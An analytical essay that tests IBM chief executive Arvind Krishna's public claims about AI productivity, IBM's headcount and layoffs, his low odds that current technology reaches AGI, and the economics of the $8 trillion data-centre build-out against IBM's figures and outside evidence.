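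He also says a company can create jobs by saving money in its back office and spending it on hiring elsewhere. In his letter in IBM's 2025 annual report, Krishna put IBM's savings at about $4.5 billion since the start of 2023, and in June 2026 he expected them to pass $5 billion a year compared with 2022 spending. He admitted that IBM had probably spent more on AI than it saved for the first six to twelve months. But companies can also use savings for things other than hiring, and in 2025 IBM paid $6.3 billion in dividends and bought ten companies.

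Krishna's evidence that AI makes developers more productive comes from inside IBM. He told The Verge that a team of 6,000 had become 45% more productive within four months of adopting an AI coding tool that IBM built, and that 30,000 others were not yet using it. By June 2026 he was saying that IBM's developers were about 40% more productive than two years earlier. In August he told CRN that AI could raise productivity by 30% to 40%, and in extreme cases by 10 to 20 times (Millward, 2026, in *In The Age Of AI, 'Who Do You Want To Trust?'*).

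The Verge's interviewer, Nilay Patel, doubted the first claim because readers who build software had told the site that such gains were not happening. The matter is hard to settle because Krishna did not explain how IBM measures productivity, and the result could be very different for lines of code, finished features or hours saved. He also gave no figure for the progress of the 30,000 developers without the tool over the same four months, so the two groups can't be compared. Krishna said the 6,000 had "embraced" the tool, so they may have been keener than the others or had work that suited it better.

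The two figures also need reconciling. If 6,000 of 36,000 developers gained 45% and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 7.5%. To reach 40% across all developers by June 2026, IBM must have spread the tool very quickly, or the other developers must have been gaining in some other way. That is possible, since AI coding tools improved a great deal in those months. But IBM also sells AI coding tools, which gives it a reason to publish its method along with its best number.

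### Has IBM's workforce grown?

In May 2025 Krishna told The Wall Street Journal that IBM had used AI agents to take over the work of some human resources staff. The Journal put the number at "a couple hundred", according to the opening quoted in Slashdot's *IBM CEO Says AI Has Replaced Hundreds of Workers*, while other outlets reported "several hundred". According to *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO* (Shibu, 2025), IBM's AskHR agent was by then automating 94% of routine human resources tasks. SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, pointed out that IBM did not say when it had cut the jobs. The workers replaced may overlap with the roughly 650 people whom Krishna described in 2023 as free for better work.

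Krishna then said that "our total employment has actually gone up", because the savings let IBM invest more in other areas, including software engineering, sales and marketing (PYMNTS's *Layoffs Due to AI Led to 'More Investment' in Other Roles*).

IBM's own figures do not support him. IBM's *Data and Policies* lists 282,200 employees at IBM and its wholly owned subsidiaries in 2023, 270,300 in 2024 and 264,300 in 2025, a fall of 6.3% over two years. When he spoke, the latest year-end count was for 2024, which was 11,900 lower than the year before.

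Two possible defenses of the claim are not very convincing. A workforce of 270,300 would be an increase from the 260,000 that reporters used in early 2023, but CRN noted at the time that IBM's latest public figure was about 282,000, for the end of 2021, and IBM reported almost the same number for 2023. IBM's purchase of the software company HashiCorp, completed in early 2025, may also have raised the count for a while, but those employees would have joined through an acquisition, not as programmers hired with money saved in human resources.

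The fall does not show that AI eliminated 17,900 jobs at IBM either, because companies cut staff for many reasons, and IBM sold its weather business during the period. Krishna told The Verge that some recent layoffs across the economy were a correction, because companies had "gorged on employment" between 2020 and 2023. That is a weak explanation for IBM, whose published headcount was about the same at the end of 2023 as at the end of 2021, though it may be true of other technology companies.

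IBM's revenue grew 6.1% in 2025 after adjusting for currency, while its workforce fell 2.2%. IBM credited its higher profit margins partly to "productivity actions". New mainframes and acquisitions also raised sales, so these figures don't isolate the effect of AI. Still, IBM looks more like a company growing without adding staff than one hiring more because its work has become cheaper.

### Graduates and layoffs

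In late October 2025, Krishna told CNN that other companies were freezing hiring or laying people off, but said of IBM, "we are the opposite". He expected IBM to hire more graduates over the next 12 months than it had in the past few years. He conceded that automation would remove some jobs, but said "on the net mix, it's a plus for us." The following Tuesday, IBM announced that it would cut thousands of workers by the end of the year.

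Fore (2025), in *IBM's CEO admits Gen Z's hiring nightmare is real*, compared the promise with the layoffs and cited Harvard University research that found junior employment falling sharply at companies that adopt AI. IBM replied that the cuts would affect a "low single-digit percentage" of its global workforce and that, with new hiring, its US headcount would stay roughly flat. It said it routinely reviewed whether it had people with the right skills and would "at times rebalance accordingly". It did not say which departments would lose staff or how many people would go, though one per cent of the workforce would have been about 2,700. Two years earlier, ITPro had complained of "mixed messaging" when Krishna said that reporters had taken his first comments on job losses out of context.

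The promise to hire graduates is compatible with the layoffs, because a company can hire 22-year-olds while dismissing 50-year-olds. Krishna's own reasoning suggests why it might. He told The Verge that dropping entry-level jobs was shortsighted, because AI could make a beginner "more like a 10-year expert" and companies would need new talent later. He also said that a graduate using AI could be three times faster than someone who had been coding a product for ten years. If he is right, graduates are better value than experienced staff, who usually earn more.

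Krishna's claim that "on the net mix, it's a plus" is harder to defend, at least for 2025, when IBM ended the year with 6,000 fewer people. The 12 months he was talking about ran to October 2026, so IBM's next year-end count will be a better test. He said in June 2026 that IBM had tripled its entry-level graduate hiring compared with 2025, which would keep the promise to graduates. But he gave no numbers, and if the 2025 intake was small, triple that could still be far fewer people than IBM laid off. He also estimated that IBM had hired 5,000 to 10,000 people in India in the past year, but gave no figure for how many had left.

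Krishna acknowledges that displacement is painful. He told Masters of Scale that business leaders should offer people new skills and other jobs, but that only about half accept and many say they want their old job back. IBM gives people six to nine months. Krishna agreed with the host's suggestion that those who refuse become the responsibility of government and society. He believes everybody will benefit if companies everywhere gain five to ten points of productivity.

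The economist Daron Acemoglu is less sure that such gains spread by themselves. In remarks that Mollman quoted alongside Krishna's in 2023, Acemoglu said that the Industrial Revolution had brought progress but also "a hundred years of much harsher conditions for working people". He wanted workers to have a stronger voice in how companies use AI, as they do in Germany. In Krishna's account of retraining, workers either accept the company's plan or leave.

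### Call centres and outsourcing

In New Delhi, Krishna said AI would probably cut the most roles in business process outsourcing (BPO), in which firms run call centres, payroll and similar work for other companies. "It doesn't go to zero," he said, but the reduction could be significant. This matters a great deal in India and the Philippines, which do much of this work for richer countries. Their working-age populations are still growing, so his 2023 argument about a shortage of workers applies less to them.

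IBM's *Form 10-K Annual Report* (2026) lists business process outsourcing among the markets in which the company's consulting arm competes. The same arm sells AI that automates such work, so Krishna's forecast is both a warning about one part of IBM's business and a sales pitch for another.

Krishna gave no figure for the reduction. If outsourcing firms lost 2% of their jobs a year, they would lose about 18% over ten years, which is within the 10% to 20% he expects for jobs in general. He thinks AI will hit this industry hardest, so he presumably expects a faster decline.

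## Why does Krishna doubt that today's AI will reach AGI or repay its cost?

In the interview The Verge published on 1 December 2025, Krishna put the odds that "the current set of known technologies gets us to AGI" at "like 0 to 1 percent". He did not call AGI impossible, and he gave neither a date nor a definition. He said this while explaining why he doubted that technology companies would earn back the trillions of dollars they had promised to spend on data centers. The two doubts are separate, because AI could make money without reaching AGI, or reach AGI and enrich only the people who use it.

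### Why language models might not be enough

Krishna's technical objection is that LLMs are "statistical in nature". They produce likely text, which can be false. He asked where "the deterministic piece" and "the knowledge piece" were. A pocket calculator is deterministic because it follows fixed rules, and it gives the same right answer every time. An LLM working alone may give a plausible but wrong answer to a long multiplication.

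Krishna thinks AGI would require fusing LLMs with "hard knowledge that people have spent thousands of years discovering." He mentioned neuro-symbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit facts and rules, but said he meant knowledge in a broader sense. Even with this combination, he said only "maybe" to reaching AGI. He expects LLMs to remain as one part of a larger system. He also expects academics to find the missing part, because he thinks companies are poorly placed to pursue something so uncertain.

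This is a reasonable hunch, but it doesn't justify 99% confidence. Krishna described how LLMs work but didn't identify any task that will always be beyond them. An LLM can already use a calculator for the multiplication. He also said that nobody in 2016 could have predicted today's LLMs, which is a good reason to be unsure what the same technology will do after several more years of work.

Krishna has apparently not revised the figure in public. His closest later remark came in a session with analysts in May 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Arvind Krishna AMA at IBM Think 2026* (2026), he rejected the idea that AI would become autonomous in the sense of being conscious, and called it a powerful tool under human control. But AGI is about what a system can do, and a system might do any office job without being conscious. Krishna is also optimistic about AI in general. In CRN Asia's *IBM CEO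 on how AI will 'surpass the boldest expectations'*, he used that phrase about the next decade. He presumably did not mean the expectations of people who predict AGI within a few years, but more modest ones.

### How the odds look after 2026

Krishna has underestimated AI before. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Krishna disagreed and put the share at 20% to 30%. By November 2026 he was telling reporters in New Delhi that AI generated nearly half of IBM's code, according to Business Standard. Amodei's prediction was much too early, at least for IBM. Krishna's figure may have been about right for 2025, but IBM passed it within 20 months.

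Much code is routine, so the share that AI writes is a weak guide to its general ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has a better measure called the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the results are weaker evidence about a lawyer's or a manager's work, but they show no sign that LLMs are reaching a limit.

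Mathematics is a more direct test of Krishna's reasoning, because it is the purest example of hard knowledge. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In the six months to early December, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026).

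Krishna could answer that this took more than statistics. A computer checked the Navier–Stokes proof using an ordinary program that applies fixed rules of logic to every step. An LLM that proposes proofs, paired with a program that rejects bad ones, looks much like the fusion he asked for. But both LLMs and proof checkers existed in December 2025. If the pairing counts as fusion, his remedy was already among the "known technologies" that he gave at most a 1% chance of reaching AGI.

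Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will match people. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. The group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked outside experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

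The panel answered in April and May, before the summer's mathematical results, and "every occupation" is a demanding test. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is thin evidence for so bold a forecast. Neither group asked whether existing technology will be enough, which is Krishna's question. The panel's dates are compatible with his view, since they leave more than 20 years for someone to invent the missing part, but the AI Futures Project's forecast is almost impossible to reconcile with it. Even at the low end, 34 of the forecast's 35 percentage points would have to depend on a technology that was unknown in December 2025 and then discovered and built in about two years.

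The events of 2026 make Krishna's odds of 0 to 1% that today's AI will reach AGI look much too low, but they have not refuted him, because no one has built a system that everyone accepts as AGI. Someone who doubts LLMs could still defend odds of, say, one in five by pointing out how little METR's tasks resemble most jobs. Krishna's forecast is also hard to refute without a definition of AGI. He could turn out to be wrong within a few years if AGI means beating most professionals at work done on a computer, but if it means learning any new job as flexibly as a person does, he could still claim to be right long after AI had transformed most offices.

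### The $8 trillion sum

Companies measure large data centers by the electricity they can draw. A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Krishna told The Verge that filling a one-gigawatt data center costs about $80 billion, and that companies chasing AGI had announced roughly 100 gigawatts in total. At that price, 100 gigawatts would cost about $8 trillion. He said the owners would need about $800 billion of profit a year "just to pay for the interest", and that there was "no way" they would get a return. He repeated the argument to Masters of Scale in June 2026 with larger numbers.

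| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised capacity | About 100 gigawatts | 125 gigawatts within two to three years |
| Total cost | $8 trillion | $8 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Profit needed each year | About $800 billion | Close to $1 trillion |
| Extra revenue needed | Not given | $4 trillion "in the best case" |

The $800 billion implies a cost of capital of 10% a year. That is high for interest alone, since companies as strong as Microsoft can borrow for much less, but it is a fair estimate of what lenders and shareholders together expect to earn. At 5%, the owners would need $400 billion.

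The equipment's short life is a bigger problem. Krishna said the owners must use it all within five years, and then "you've got to throw it away and refill it." Tom's Hardware's *IBM CEO warns that ongoing trillion-dollar AI data center buildout is unsustainable* noted that the investor Michael Burry had similarly questioned whether cloud companies were assuming too long a life for their chips. Krishna's $800 billion does not include replacement. Replacing $8 trillion of equipment over five years would cost another $1.6 trillion a year, twice as much as the interest.

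Earlier in the same interview, however, he had argued nearly the opposite. The interviewer, Nilay Patel, said that AI chips wear out, unlike the fibre-optic cable of the 1990s. Krishna replied that the concrete, steel, power plants, networking and storage would outlast the chips, and suggested that about half of the investment would still be useful after five years. If so, replacement would cost $800 billion a year, and the owners would need to earn about $1.6 trillion rather than $2.4 trillion, before paying for electricity and staff.

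Even the chips may keep their value longer than Krishna assumed. He told Masters of Scale that the hourly rental price of GPUs, the chips that run most AI, had doubled in six months, which gives owners little reason to throw them away.

He also assumed companies would build everything they had announced. *IBM CEO warns there's 'no way' hyperscalers like Google and Amazon will* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) compares his numbers with estimates from Goldman Sachs. In 2025 all the world's data centers used about 55 gigawatts, of which AI took 14%, or just under 8. Goldman thought the total might reach 84 gigawatts by 2027. Adding 125 gigawatts for AI alone in two or three years would therefore more than triple the size of an industry that took decades to build. Krishna seems aware of this, because in June he called the announcements "verbal promises".

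If companies build only a third of the promised capacity, they spend a third as much and need a third of the profit. So his calculation is better evidence that the promised data centers cannot all make money than that any particular one will lose it. At his prices, each gigawatt has to bring in about $8 billion a year for investors, plus the cost of replacing worn-out chips. The first few gigawatts might easily earn that, but the hundredth might not, because the customers with the most valuable uses for AI would already have all the computing power they wanted.

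Finally, the calculation uses today's prices, though Krishna expects AI to become at least 30 times cheaper to run within about five years. He reasoned that better chips, new chip designs and better software might each bring a tenfold gain, or a thousandfold together, and took roughly the square root to be cautious. The chip estimate is generous, because he based it on computing power per dollar doubling every two years, which yields slightly less than a sixfold gain in five years. IBM's own work gives his software claim some support. In October 2026 he told analysts that an open-source project IBM had developed with Red Hat and Google let customers run large models at a fifth to a tenth of the cost (Kovar, 2026, *IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off*).

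Cheaper computing would not necessarily help investors recover their money. A one-gigawatt data center might still cost $80 billion to fill but do 30 times as much work. If competition forced owners to pass the whole saving on to customers, customers would have to use 30 times as much AI to keep the owners' revenue the same. People tend to use much more of something when it gets that much cheaper. Krishna relies on this when he argues that cheap software will create jobs for programmers, but he did not apply the same reasoning to data centers.

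### Is it a bubble?

When Patel asked whether AI was in a bubble, Krishna said no. He thought it made sense for a company to spend another $50 billion on a slightly better model if it attracted 200 million more users. That is $250 per additional user, or about a year of a $20 monthly subscription, before the cost of running the model. But most chatbot users pay nothing. He expected two or three of every ten competitors to "make a ton of money". Others would buy the losers' assets for perhaps 30 cents on the dollar and use them profitably, as companies did with fibre-optic cable after the crash of 2000.

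Most people would call that a bubble, because investors who recover 30 cents on the dollar have lost most of their money, even if society keeps a useful network. Krishna judges the spending "at a national or an aggregate investor level", where one firm's loss can let another buy assets cheaply. That explains how he can deny a bubble and also see "no way" to a return on the full $8 trillion, but a pension fund that had lent to a failed company would still lose money.

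His prediction about who would lose money is also strange. He said that shareholders' equity would earn a return but some of the debt would not. A company pays its lenders before its shareholders, so he must have meant that the likely winners were using their own money and the likely losers were borrowing. By June he was more pessimistic. Asked about signs of a bubble, he answered with the arithmetic and said he did not "see the economics of that at all", though he still thought at least half of the projects would work out well.

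### If models become commodities, who profits?

Krishna told Masters of Scale that foundation models would become commodities within one to three years, meaning that customers could switch between them at very little cost. He thought the market had room for three or four models, not the dozen that companies were then pursuing.

This prediction strengthens his case against the data centers. He believes AI will bring businesses "trillions of dollars of productivity", which is an obvious possible source of the $4 trillion of revenue that he could not locate in June. In the same interview he hoped for five to ten points of productivity in every enterprise. The world economy produces roughly $115 trillion a year, so a gain of that size would be worth very roughly $6 trillion to $12 trillion. To earn that $4 trillion, AI suppliers would have to collect between a third and two-thirds of the gain.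 If customers can switch freely, they will keep most of it, and AI could be enormously useful but still a bad investment for the companies that built it.

He also said that token prices were "going to go way up" because they had to justify the capital spending. That is hard to reconcile with his other claims. In a commodity market, a seller can't charge more just because it spent too much on its factory. Prices can rise for a while when computing power is scarce, and the doubling of GPU prices suggests that it was. But Krishna also expects cheap open-weight models to do most of the work, and he has long thought that prices would fall. At IBM's 2025 conference, he said that no law of computer science required AI to stay expensive or large, according to ITPro's *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna bangs the drum for smaller AI models*.

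Models are not yet commodities like iron. In IBM's chip-design test, the leading proprietary model found a design about four times as good as the open model's, and a customer finishing a chip would pay for that. Krishna conceded to SiliconANGLE's analysts that switching models took some work. Bellio (2026) also points out in *The price of AI is not the cost of AI*, an article on IBM's own website, that a smaller model's savings disappear if it needs extra corrections. Models seem likely to become commodities first for routine work such as summarising documents, where several are already good enough, and last for the hardest problems, where customers have most reason to pay for the best.

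If the value does move away from models, Krishna expects it to go to the "platform layer". IBM sells that kind of software and does not own data centers on the scale of Amazon's. Morgan (2025), in *IBM's CEO Says GenAI Is Great For Enterprise*, raised the possibility that Krishna had "a bad case of sour grapes" because Nvidia, rather than IBM, dominates AI hardware, but also suggested that he might simply be the adult in the room. Krishna's commercial interest is a good reason to check his assumptions, but it does not affect his multiplication of 80 by 100 to get 8,000.

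### The July 2026 profit warning

On 14 July 2026, eight days before IBM's results were due, Krishna published a letter to investors admitting that the second quarter had gone badly. IBM had expected some disruption but underestimated how much money its customers would move into servers, storage and memory to secure equipment for AI. "What played out was worse than our expectations," he wrote, according to IANS's *IBM CEO admits AI infrastructure spending hit harder than expected* (2026). He also blamed IBM for adapting too slowly and failing to close large deals on time. Revenue rose only 1%, to $17.2 billion, with mainframes and their software especially weak.

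IBM's shares fell by about 25%, one of the largest drops in its history. Krishna told CRN that he had published early because hard things are best done sooner (Millward, 2026, *IBM CEO's Letter To Investors Spoke To Deeply Held Leadership Principle*). Much of the business that seemed lost was only delayed. A third of the delayed deals had come back by 23 July, according to Colombo (2026, *IBM CEO addresses Wall Street tech panic after delayed enterprise software deals*). By 11 August the shares had recovered part of their fall but were still about 19% below their price before the letter. In October IBM reported higher revenue, and Red Hat's bookings were again growing at a high-teens percentage rate.

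The warning shows that Krishna misjudged how eagerly companies, including ones he knew well, would buy AI hardware, but not that he was wrong about the return. Some customers were buying early because they expected prices to rise, which doesn't make the equipment any more profitable.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan a combined capital expenditure of up to about $740 billion in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). With Oracle, they had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so firm commitments by the biggest builders are still well below Krishna's $8 trillion. But at his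 10%, even $3 trillion would require $300 billion of profit a year, and the spending has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

Chipmakers earn revenue from all this spending, but their customers will recover the cost only if the final users of AI are willing to spend enough, year after year. Krishna told Masters of Scale that everybody in tech was losing money on AI. That may well be true of many companies that buy Nvidia's chips, though it cannot be true of Nvidia itself.

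The best sign for the investors comes from Krishna's November article for Fortune, where he wrote that in 2026 the world would, for the first time, spend more on running AI systems than on training them. Companies that run AI every day presumably get something from it. But he also described companies capping tokens and reserving the best models for a few approved users. Their pilots had cost so little that nobody tracked the spending, he wrote, while running AI in production "costs real money". If customers are already rationing AI at current prices, suppliers will struggle to earn another $4 trillion by charging more, and will have to find a great deal of new work for AI to do.
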